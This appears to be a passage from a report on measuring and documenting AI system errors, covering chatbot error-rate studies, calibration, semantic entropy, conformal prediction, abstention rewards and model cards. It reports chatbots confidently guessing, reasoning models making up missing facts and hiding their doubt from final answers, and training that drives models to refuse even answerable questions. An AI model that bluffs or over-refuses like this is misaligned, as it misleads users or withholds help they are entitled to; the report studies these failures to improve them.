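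Then they counted by prediction. At each hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by patient gives better results partly because it ignores false alerts that came long before a patient developed sepsis. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study also found lower figures by prediction, but they fell only to between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour window, so the size of the drop depends on the site and the method. Counting by prediction better reflects the work of a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

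The Boston figures also show how an overall rate can hide differences between age groups. At a threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall, but only 35% among patients under 34, compared with 67% among those over 69. The younger group had only 54 cases, so its interval is wide (24% to 49%), but it is still well below the older group's (63% to 71%). Yet the AUC was higher for the younger patients (0.87 against 0.75), so a hospital that compared only AUCs would have concluded that the model worked better for them. The model ranked younger patients well by risk, but most of those who developed sepsis never reached the threshold.

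### When the answer key is wrong

To count errors, testers compare a system's output with an answer key, a record of what the output should have been. Mistakes in the key distort the measured error rate most for systems that make few errors. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and two systems have true error rates of 2% and 4%. If neither system repeats the key's mistakes, their measured error rates will be 6.9% and 8.8%. The better system makes half as many errors as the other, but it appears to make only about a fifth fewer.

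The answer keys in the sepsis studies can be wrong. Wong and colleagues' 2026 definition counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis and nobody treated it, the key records "no sepsis", and a correct alert counts as a false alarm. The key can also err in the model's favour, because an alert may prompt a doctor to place the orders that help make the patient a recorded case. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they found, although recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version arrived.

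Experts can check an answer key by re-grading a sample of cases without seeing the system's output. Re-checking only the cases the system got "wrong" is less work, but it can only lower the measured error rate, because it never finds the cases where the system and the key made the same mistake.

### Error rates for people using the system

A model's score is also a poor guide to how well people do with its help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or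 a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better than these users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and their users did in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

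In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Many participants then did not pick the right suggestion. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants' final lists were hardly more accurate.

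Common substitutes for a test with people did not predict these results. On medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well in different scenarios from the human participants.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are well behind those in use now. They expect newer models to score higher when tested alone, but leave open whether users would benefit. The gap between the models' scores and their users' scores could have narrowed if newer chatbots are better at asking for missing symptoms. A provider would have to test that with people before putting the model's own score on a label for patients.

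The study also set a useful example by checking its grading. A program graded participants' answers against the doctors' lists, and the researchers found that it had graded four incorrectly out of 200 they had scored by hand.

### Recent error rates for chatbots

Published error rates for popular chatbots run from about 5% to 50%, largely because testers asked different questions and counted different things.

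Several of the tests concern news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded chatbots' answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* used multiple-choice questions that researchers wrote each day from that day's BBC reports. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* covers a test by the start-up Forum AI that used more than 3,100 questions.

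Medindia describes an audit in the journal BMJ Open that tested five chatbots on 50 health questions each. The last example is Cicek's test of scientific claims.

| Source | Systems and date | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity; published October 2025 | Any significant problem | 45% of answers |
| Stanford HAI | Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro (the best of six chatbots); February 2026 | Wrong choice on a question about that day's news | 4.4%, 5.0%, 6.3% |
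| NewsGuard | 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2; January 2026 | Repeating a false claim | Over 28% |
| The Straits Times | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok; published May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% overall, nearly 52% for Grok |
| Medindia | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, DeepSeek; February 2025 | Health advice that could lead to harm or useless treatment | 50% |
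| HealthDay | ChatGPT, version not given; reported March 2026 | Wrong verdict on a scientific claim | About 20% |

The EBU's 45% includes answers with poor sourcing as well as those with false statements. Poor sourcing affected 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Stanford's much lower figures come from questions that listed the right answer among the options, unlike the questions people type themselves.

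Guessing helped even more on Cicek's test, because a guess between "true" and "false" is right half the time. If ChatGPT judged 60% of the claims correctly without guessing and guessed on the rest, it would get 60 + 20 = 80% right. This is how the researchers turned an accuracy of about 80% into a score of 60%.

NewsGuard and the BMJ Open researchers deliberately chose difficult material, so their rates would overstate errors on ordinary questions, as the BMJ Open researchers acknowledge. About 40 of the 50 worst answers in their audit came from open-ended questions, which suggests that a label should give separate figures for closed questions, such as "Is this true?", and open-ended ones, such as "What should I try?". Forum AI's rates depend on an AI grader that the company built. Before relying on those rates, a reader would want to know how often people agreed with the grader's verdicts,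 a check that Bean and colleagues made on their own program.

Most of these figures describe systems that developers have since replaced or updated. The health audit is more than a year and a half old. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat its study on a rolling basis, but in July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results.

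The charity Full Fact began a more recent, daily test in mid-July 2026 and published it as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. TRT Haber's Turkish news report on the findings, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, gives no overall error rate but describes the chatbots as usually right. Their mistakes often involved facts that had changed. On 15 September, for example, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

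Gemini made a subtler mistake when Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, to get 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. A grader without the official half-year figure could easily have marked the answer correct.

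Few of these chatbots seem to decline questions they cannot answer. In the BMJ Open audit, the chatbots refused only 2 of 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI. The Open Data Institute likewise found that chatbots rarely admitted not knowing and tried to answer every question, even when their answers were incomplete or wrong.

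## Getting a system to signal doubt about a single answer

An error rate describes all of a system's answers together. If a label gives the council chatbot's error rate as 5%, a resident who asks about her housing allowance still can't tell whether her answer is among the 5%. She needs an uncertainty signal, which is a number, phrase, mark or refusal that shows how doubtful a particular answer is. Engineers can get such a signal from the probabilities the model computes, its reply to a follow-up question about its answer, disagreement among repeated answers, or a comparison with past cases. They can also train the model to decline to answer.

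### Checking confidence against results

Suppose the chatbot attaches a confidence percentage to each answer. Staff check 100 answers it gave at 90% confidence and find that 70 are right, so the stated confidence is 20 points too high. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that about 90 in 100 of its 90% answers are right and about 60 in 100 of its 60% answers are.

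Testers usually summarize the gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy in one figure, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands by confidence, measure the gap in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. If the council's test also included 300 answers at 60% confidence, 180 of them right, the gap in that band would be zero and the overall error would be (100 × 20 + 300 × 0)/400 = 5 points. That average looks small even though the gap is 20 points for the answers that residents have most reason to trust. A label should therefore give the gap for the highest band as well as the average.

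A system can be calibrated and still not help residents decide which answers to check. If the chatbot gets 70% of all questions right and attaches "70%" to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but every answer looks equally reliable. To be useful, confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUC, which the sepsis researchers used to compare patients, can measure this. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A constant 70% has an AUC of 0.5, the same as would be expected from assigning confidence at random.

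In practice, a signal can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared several signals for the same language model on questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. A simple formula trained to estimate confidence from the model's internal values had a calibration error of only 10 points, but an AUC of 0.55. The average probability of the words in the answer had a calibration error of 36 points, but an AUC of 0.72.

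The word probabilities would be easier to repair. If answers marked 95% are right 55% of the time, and answers marked 99% are right 75% of the time, staff can show residents the tested figures instead. But if a signal is about the same for right and wrong answers, relabelling it won't separate them.

### Word probabilities and stated confidence

A language model gives a probability to each fragment of its answer, and multiplying these together gives the probability of that exact wording. Engineers usually adjust the result for length, because otherwise long answers would look more doubtful than short ones.

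Using the probability of an answer to measure doubt works best for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In free text, the same correct answer can take many forms. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". If a model gave these probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, none of them would look likely, even though the model would be certain to name Paris.

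Models that write out intermediate steps before they answer have the opposite problem. The steps usually contain the answer before the model states it, so the final words get a high probability whether they are right or wrong. Damani and colleagues attribute the 36-point gap in their test to this. Some providers also withhold the probabilities. Outsiders had no access to GPT-4's when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments.

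Anyone can ask a chatbot how confident it is. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) did this with a second prompt after the answer, which asked for a whole number between 0 and 100. But the model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its text, and ordinary training does little to make it match how often the model is right. Damani and colleagues had a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions and state its confidence. It got 39.7% right, with a calibration error of 53 points. After they trained it in the standard way, rewarding only right answers, it got 63% right, with a calibration error of 37 points and an AUC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would have the same calibration error (100 − 63 = 37) and AUC.

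A model can also express doubt in phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". Testers have to decide what percentage each phrase stands for before they can check the model's calibration. Numbers are easier to check but can sound odd in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

A model may also have a usable confidence signal and still answer when it should decline. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence of Gemma 27B, one of Google's openly available models, and then gave it the option of abstaining in 1,000 trials. The model abstained more often when its confidence was low, but without further instructions it tended to do so only below about 39%. When told to answer only above a stated threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but it gave its own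 confidence too little weight. An extra percentage point of confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold. A provider that instructs a model to "answer only if you are 80% sure" should therefore measure how often its answers are right under that instruction.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

Farquhar and colleagues use the word "confabulation" for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that the model might have given a different one if asked again. They asked a language model for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes named the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D), although the question was identical each time. Their method, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning of the answers varies:

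1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with the usual randomness in how it picks words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second program judges.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group, *p*, and calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, even if their wording differs. If six answers are G12C and four are G12D, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67. Ten different answers give ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the maximum. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any chatbot. The standard version also uses the model's probabilities and performs about as well.

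Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for telling wrong answers from right ones. Entropy calculated from wording alone averaged 0.69, asking the model whether its own answer was true averaged 0.70, and a method trained on labelled examples of right and wrong answers averaged 0.69. The trained method got worse when the questions came from a different source, while semantic entropy needs no labelled examples. An AUC of 0.79 still means that in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one looks more doubtful.

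Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats. In Full Fact's September test, DeepSeek named a prime minister who had left office in July. If the cause was out-of-date training text, ten attempts would probably all have produced the same name, giving an entropy of 0. The method can also raise false alarms. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the program that groups answers treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers when the question was when a television service was launched.

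Whole paragraphs are hard to compare because each contains many claims, and two versions may differ only in the order of their facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a program to split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They asked GPT-4 each question three more times and compared the new answers with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it requires many extra requests for every paragraph.

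Most of the models in these tests date from 2023. Asking a model about its own answer seemed to work better with larger models, so that method may have caught up since.

Kalai and colleagues tested a version that takes less computation on newer models for their 2026 paper. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the user the first answer; otherwise it abstained. On the 4,326 factual questions they had also put to GPT-5-mini, this reduced the number of wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but also the number of right ones.

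It is hard to filter out wrong answers without losing some right ones. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 70% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer on the rest. Two attempts will both be right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), both be wrong 9% of the time, and disagree 42% of the time. Answering only when the two attempts agree cuts wrong answers from 30% to 9%, but it also cuts right answers from 70% to 49%.

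### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee that these signals lack. It turns a system's scores into a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A longer list indicates more doubt.

Suppose the council uses a model to route letters to departments. Staff take 99 past letters that the model was not trained on and look up the department each should have gone to. They score each letter as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right department, so a high score means the model did badly. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the system lists, for every new letter, each department whose probability is at least 0.15 (1 − 0.85).

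For a letter about a leaking roof, the model might give housing 0.92 and every other department less than 0.15, so the list is just "housing". For a letter about rent arrears, it might give housing 0.45, benefits 0.40, council tax 0.10 and parking 0.05. The list is then "housing or benefits", and a clerk reads the letter before forwarding it.

The cut-off works because, if the new letter comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. The right department makes the list if the new score takes one of the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90/100. For *n* past cases, the cut-off is the score at position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. The method works even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are uncalibrated, but a poor model produces longer lists.

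The guarantee holds on average, not for each person. Suppose 900 of the next 1,000 letters are in English and 100 are in Polish. If the list includes the right department for 855 of the English letters (95%) and 45 of the Polish ones (45%), the total is 900, which meets the 90% guarantee. But the list leaves out the right department for more than half of the Polish letters. The council can set a separate cut-off for Polish letters if it has enough past ones, but it can't set one for an individual because it doesn't have enough past letters just like hers.

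Short lists need the same caution. The 90% guarantee applies to lists of all lengths together, so if the longer lists are nearly always right, lists with only one department can be wrong more than 10% of the time, even though they look certain.

The 90% success rate is also an average over the possible sets of past letters. If the council drew many different sets of 99 letters, about 95 in 100 of the resulting cut-offs would have a true success rate between 83% and 95%. Larger sets would narrow this range.

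Distribution shift breaks the guarantee. If the government introduces a new benefit in April, letters about it will look unlike anything in the old sample. Their scores will tend to be higher, so they will no longer be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If 30 in 100 of these letters score above 0.85, the list will contain the right department for only 70% of the new letters, while the label still reads 90%. Staff would discover this only by checking new letters.

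The same method can set the point at which a chatbot declines to answer, even though a chatbot cannot list every sentence it might write. Staff ask it each of a set of past questions several times, measure how much its answers disagree, and find a cut-off that keeps wrong answers below a chosen rate. The chatbot then declines to answer when disagreement is above the cut-off. The method has the same limits here as it does for the letters.

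### Why models have learned to guess

Arbitrary facts that appear only once in the training text cause errors in a base model, but that does not explain why a finished chatbot so seldom says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false details.

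Under right-or-wrong grading, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose versions that guess. Kalai and colleagues report that on a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

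Human preferences also discourage chatbots from expressing doubt. Developers often train chatbots on the judgments of people who compare pairs of answers. These people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and the model learns to give the answers they prefer.

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring of existing benchmarks. Each question would come with a confidence threshold *t* and an instruction to answer only above it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, it earns on average

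*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*, so a model scores best by answering in exactly those cases and abstaining otherwise. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2; the 2026 version has 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. Under plain accuracy, the same guess scores +0.6 on average.

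The table applies the rule to 100 questions put to a calibrated chatbot. It is 95% confident on 40 of them (38 right), 70% confident on 30 (21 right) and 40% confident on 30 (12 right).

| Policy | Answers given | Wrong answers | Right answers withheld | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 29 | 0 | 71 | 42 | −16 |
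| Decline below 50% | 70 | 11 | 12 | 59 | 48 | 26 |
| Decline below 75% | 40 | 2 | 33 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

A system scored on plain accuracy does best by answering everything. If each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5), it does best by declining when its confidence is below 50%, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%. But declining below 75% withholds 33 answers that would have been right to avoid 27 that would have been wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error would harm the resident.

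Some Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, so that one model can do well under different penalties by adjusting how often it answers. When the penalty is hidden, a model that answers less often and one that answers more often each do best under a different rule, and developers will argue about which rule is fair.

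In a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. The consistency check, which had lowered the models' plain accuracy, raised their scores at every penalty. Newer models now exist and may adjust better.

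The proposal leaves the choice of threshold open. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a false capacity limit for a lift, but a single penalty would apply equally to both errors. Residents won't type a penalty into the chat window, so the council would have to choose the threshold for them, put it in the chatbot's standing instructions, and test whether the chatbot follows it.

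### What developers ask of their models

Developers have also begun to write down how their models should handle doubt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) says a model can reduce the impact of its mistakes by expressing uncertainty, trying to avoid factual errors and giving users what they need to make their own decisions.

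In an earlier release of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, a default that context can override, according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rules against lying and factual errors rank one level higher. A company that builds a product on the model and asks for short, definite answers might therefore get fewer expressions of doubt without asking for that. OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, call this order vague. It does not specify how likely an answer must be to be right before the model should give it.

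Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, a long document published on 21 January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that it plays a crucial role in training the company's model, Claude. Its section on ethics sets out "high standards of honesty", which include being calibrated, as thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Calibration is a more exact aim than "express uncertainty", since a model can miss it by sounding too doubtful as well as too sure.

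A buyer can't tell from either document whether a model meets the aim. Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, a report on its tests and risks. It would help buyers if the card gave the shares of a named set of questions that the model got right, got wrong and declined, along with the model's calibration error if it states its confidence.

### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes a model should decline because the question itself cannot be answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The model should ask what the dog weighs.

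Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions of this sort. Some leave out a necessary detail, some rest on a false premise, and others have no known answer, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made unanswerable maths problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones. They counted caveats and requests for clarification as abstentions, along with "I don't know".

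In a test of 20 models from 2024 and 2025, scores for abstaining (declining to answer when they should) ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. The Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion adjustable values abstained about as well as the one with 8 billion.

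Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science problems, their speciality. They often made up the information missing from a question and gave a definite answer. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, it got more of the answerable questions right, but it abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often.

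The models often expressed doubt in their written steps but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found signs inside reasoning models that a problem was unsolvable, although the models did not abstain. A provider that shows only the final answer may therefore be hiding a signal the system has already produced. Showing the steps would be an imperfect solution, because models also express doubt there about questions they can answer.

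Standing instructions that describe when to abstain helped both kinds of model and caused few needless refusals. They are the cheapest option for a council that buys a chatbot and cannot retrain it, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that they fix the underlying weakness.

A language model graded all the answers, and it agreed with human graders on 88% of a sample. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the drop of 24% appeared across the datasets. The models are several generations old, so the percentages should not go on a label for a current product. A buyer can repeat this test more easily than most other tests, by deleting a necessary detail from each of 50 real questions and counting how often the chatbot asks for the missing detail.

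### Training for calibration and abstention

Developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, a lucky guess gets the same score as a well-founded answer, and an honest refusal to answer gets the same score as a false claim.

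Damani and colleagues changed the score so that it also depends on stated confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and its reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is called the Brier score, after a rule for judging weather forecasts. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but 0.20 if it states 100% and 0.27 if it states 30%. Honest confidence always does best. With honest confidence, an answer whose chance of being right is *p* earns *p*² on average, so the model also does best by giving its likeliest answer.

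With a logarithmic penalty, also common in forecasting, the model could gain by giving deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19 on average, even if the model reports its confidence honestly. An answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with a set of paragraphs to read. They removed one of the two paragraphs containing the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. Compared with standard training, the new reward cut the calibration error from 37 points to 3, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. In another experiment, with maths problems, the calibration error fell from 26 points to 10.

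The improvement only partly carried over to new tasks. On six other question sets, the calibration error averaged 21 points, compared with 46 after standard training and 40 before any training. That is about the same gap as for the chatbot that was right 70% of the time when it stated 90% confidence. The AUC was 0.69 on the original task and 0.68 on the new ones, so the system still assigned many wrong answers more confidence than right ones. A provider can't use a calibration figure from a developer's test on a label for a different use.

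Other researchers reward abstention directly. In *TruthRL* (2025), a right answer earns 1, abstaining 0 and a false answer −1, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. The training method gives the model several attempts at each question and favours those that score above the group's average. It couldn't favour abstaining over a false answer if both earned the same reward, but it can with three levels of reward.

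A fixed reward for abstaining can backfire, according to *KARL* (2026). Early in training, a model gets most hard questions wrong. Out of eight attempts at a question, six might be wrong and two might be refusals. If a wrong answer scores −1 and a refusal scores 0, the average is −0.75. The refusals score above the average, so training makes them more likely. After many such questions, all eight attempts may be refusals. They then all earn the same score, so the model has nothing to learn from, even on questions it could have learned to answer. The paper calls this an "abstention trap" and reports that it can reduce accuracy.

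Several methods from 2026 therefore vary the reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, first estimates how often the model gets each question right when it cannot refuse. If it succeeds 80% of the time, refusing earns 0.2 and an attempt earns 0.8 on average; at 30%, refusing earns 0.7 and an attempt 0.3. The method also penalizes the model for refusing too many questions in a batch.

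*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the reward during training, based on the model's several attempts at each question. On AbstentionBench, the resulting model did better than one trained with a fixed three-level reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and it preserved accuracy. That is just over half the datasets, so the advantage of a varying reward is modest on this evidence.

With any method, developers have to decide how many answers to give up. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. The number of answers given up can be large. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained and made many errors, with a reward that favours admitting uncertainty over answering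 wrongly. Afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers conclude that it declined when uncertain, not at random.

If residents send the council 50,000 questions a year and the chatbot declines 55% of them, staff have to answer 27,500 by email or phone. Most residents' questions are less obscure than PopQA's, so the real number would probably be lower. The council can estimate the number by running the chatbot on a sample of last year's questions and counting every refusal, including those where the chatbot would have been right.

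## Writing the document that states a system's limits

After these tests, the council's staff know how often the chatbot is wrong, in which languages, and how many questions it declines. Someone has to write the results down for the manager who has to approve the chatbot and the colleague who will take over from her next year, neither of whom saw the tests.

### What the reader has to decide

The manager must decide whether to put the chatbot on the website, which residents it should serve, and what staff should check. Suppose it gets 4% of English questions and 15% of Polish ones wrong, while the council's phone staff get 8% wrong in both languages. If nine in ten questions are in English and the rest in Polish, the chatbot's overall error rate is about 5%. If the manager saw only that figure, she would think the chatbot was more accurate than the phone staff in both languages. With the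 error rate for each language, she could launch it in English only, or ask a Polish-speaking clerk to check the Polish answers before they go out.

The buyer also needs the 8% figure for the phone line. A supplier can report how often its system errs, but she has to find out herself how often people make the same mistakes now.

The writer can test each sentence by asking what a manager deciding how to use a chatbot would do differently if the sentence were false. She would make the same choice whether the model had 7 billion adjustable values or 70 billion, so the document can leave that number out. If nobody has tested the chatbot on questions about appeals, she might send those questions to a person, so that fact belongs near the top.

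### Model cards, datasheets, system cards and labels

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short document to accompany each trained model. A model card has nine sections, and the model's limits appear mainly in four of them. "Intended use" includes uses the developers rule out. "Factors" names the groups, equipment and conditions that might affect performance. "Quantitative analyses" gives results for each of these factors, with confidence intervals where possible, and "Caveats and recommendations" covers anything the other sections leave out.

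The proposal also calls for results on combinations of groups. One of its example cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A single figure for all men, or for all older people, would have made the problem look smaller.

A datasheet describes the data instead of the model. Gebru and colleagues wrote a list of questions for people who assemble a dataset, including why they collected it, what is missing, and which tasks nobody should use it for. The datasheet is the place to record faults that a buyer could miss by reading only the model card, such as the clinic's telephone cancellations being logged as absences.

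The system cards that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish are much longer than model cards, and they cover safeguards as well as the model. Much of the text concerns dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, so a council that runs a benefits chatbot on the model could read all of it without learning how often the chatbot gets questions about housing allowance wrong. The developer couldn't have told the council this, because the chatbot combines the model with standing instructions and a store of benefits pages, and a wrong answer may come from an outdated page. Whoever builds a product on someone else's model therefore has to test the product and write a separate document for it.

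Product-style labels imitate the nutrition panel on food. They have a few fixed fields in the same order, so buyers can compare products quickly. Apple's privacy labels for apps are a well-known example. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) note in *When Life Gives You AI* that such labels often fail in practice because companies report selectively or make the information too hard to digest. A short label also has no room for the details readers need to act on a limitation, so it works best as the first page of a longer document.

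### Rewriting a vague limitation

"The system may be less accurate for some groups" is true of nearly every system, so the manager can't act on it. The version below could replace it. All the figures are invented.

> In September 2026 we tested version 3.2 of the chatbot on 300 English and 200 Polish questions, drawn at random from residents' emails. We counted an answer as wrong if it was false or left out something the resident needed. The chatbot got 12 of the English questions wrong (4%; 95% interval 2% to 7%) and 30 of the Polish ones (15%; 11% to 21%). Of the Polish errors, 21 were wrong deadlines, usually last year's, so every deadline in a Polish answer should be checked against the benefits page. We have not tested other languages or questions about appeals, so the chatbot should not be used for these. We will test again by March 2027, and before any change of version.

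This takes about 120 words instead of ten, but each detail has a purpose. The two intervals do not overlap, so the gap between the languages is unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone who doubts the intervals can recalculate them from the counts. Next year's manager can use the version number and date to check whether the results still apply to her system.

The sentence about deadlines may be the most valuable. If clerks catch all 21 wrong deadlines, 9 errors remain in 200 answers, or 4.5%, which is close to the English rate. The real figure would be higher because clerks will miss some, but the council now has a quick check that catches most of the errors. With only the error rate, it would have had to choose between checking every Polish answer and checking none.

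When the writer has no figure to give, "We have not tested this" is better than "may be less accurate", because "may" suggests that somebody tested the system and found a small difference.

A supplier may worry that a rival with a vaguer document will look safer. Honesty does put a supplier at a disadvantage when only some suppliers are honest, which is one reason to make them all fill in the same fields.

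### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use to the organisations that deploy them. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or decide who qualifies for public benefits, but probably not a chatbot that only explains the rules on benefits. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also cover foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

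Article 13 requires results for particular groups only "when appropriate" and does not itself require a sample size or a confidence interval, so a provider might argue that "96% accurate" is enough. The instructions are intended for organisations, so a person whose loan application the system scored has no right under the article to see them.

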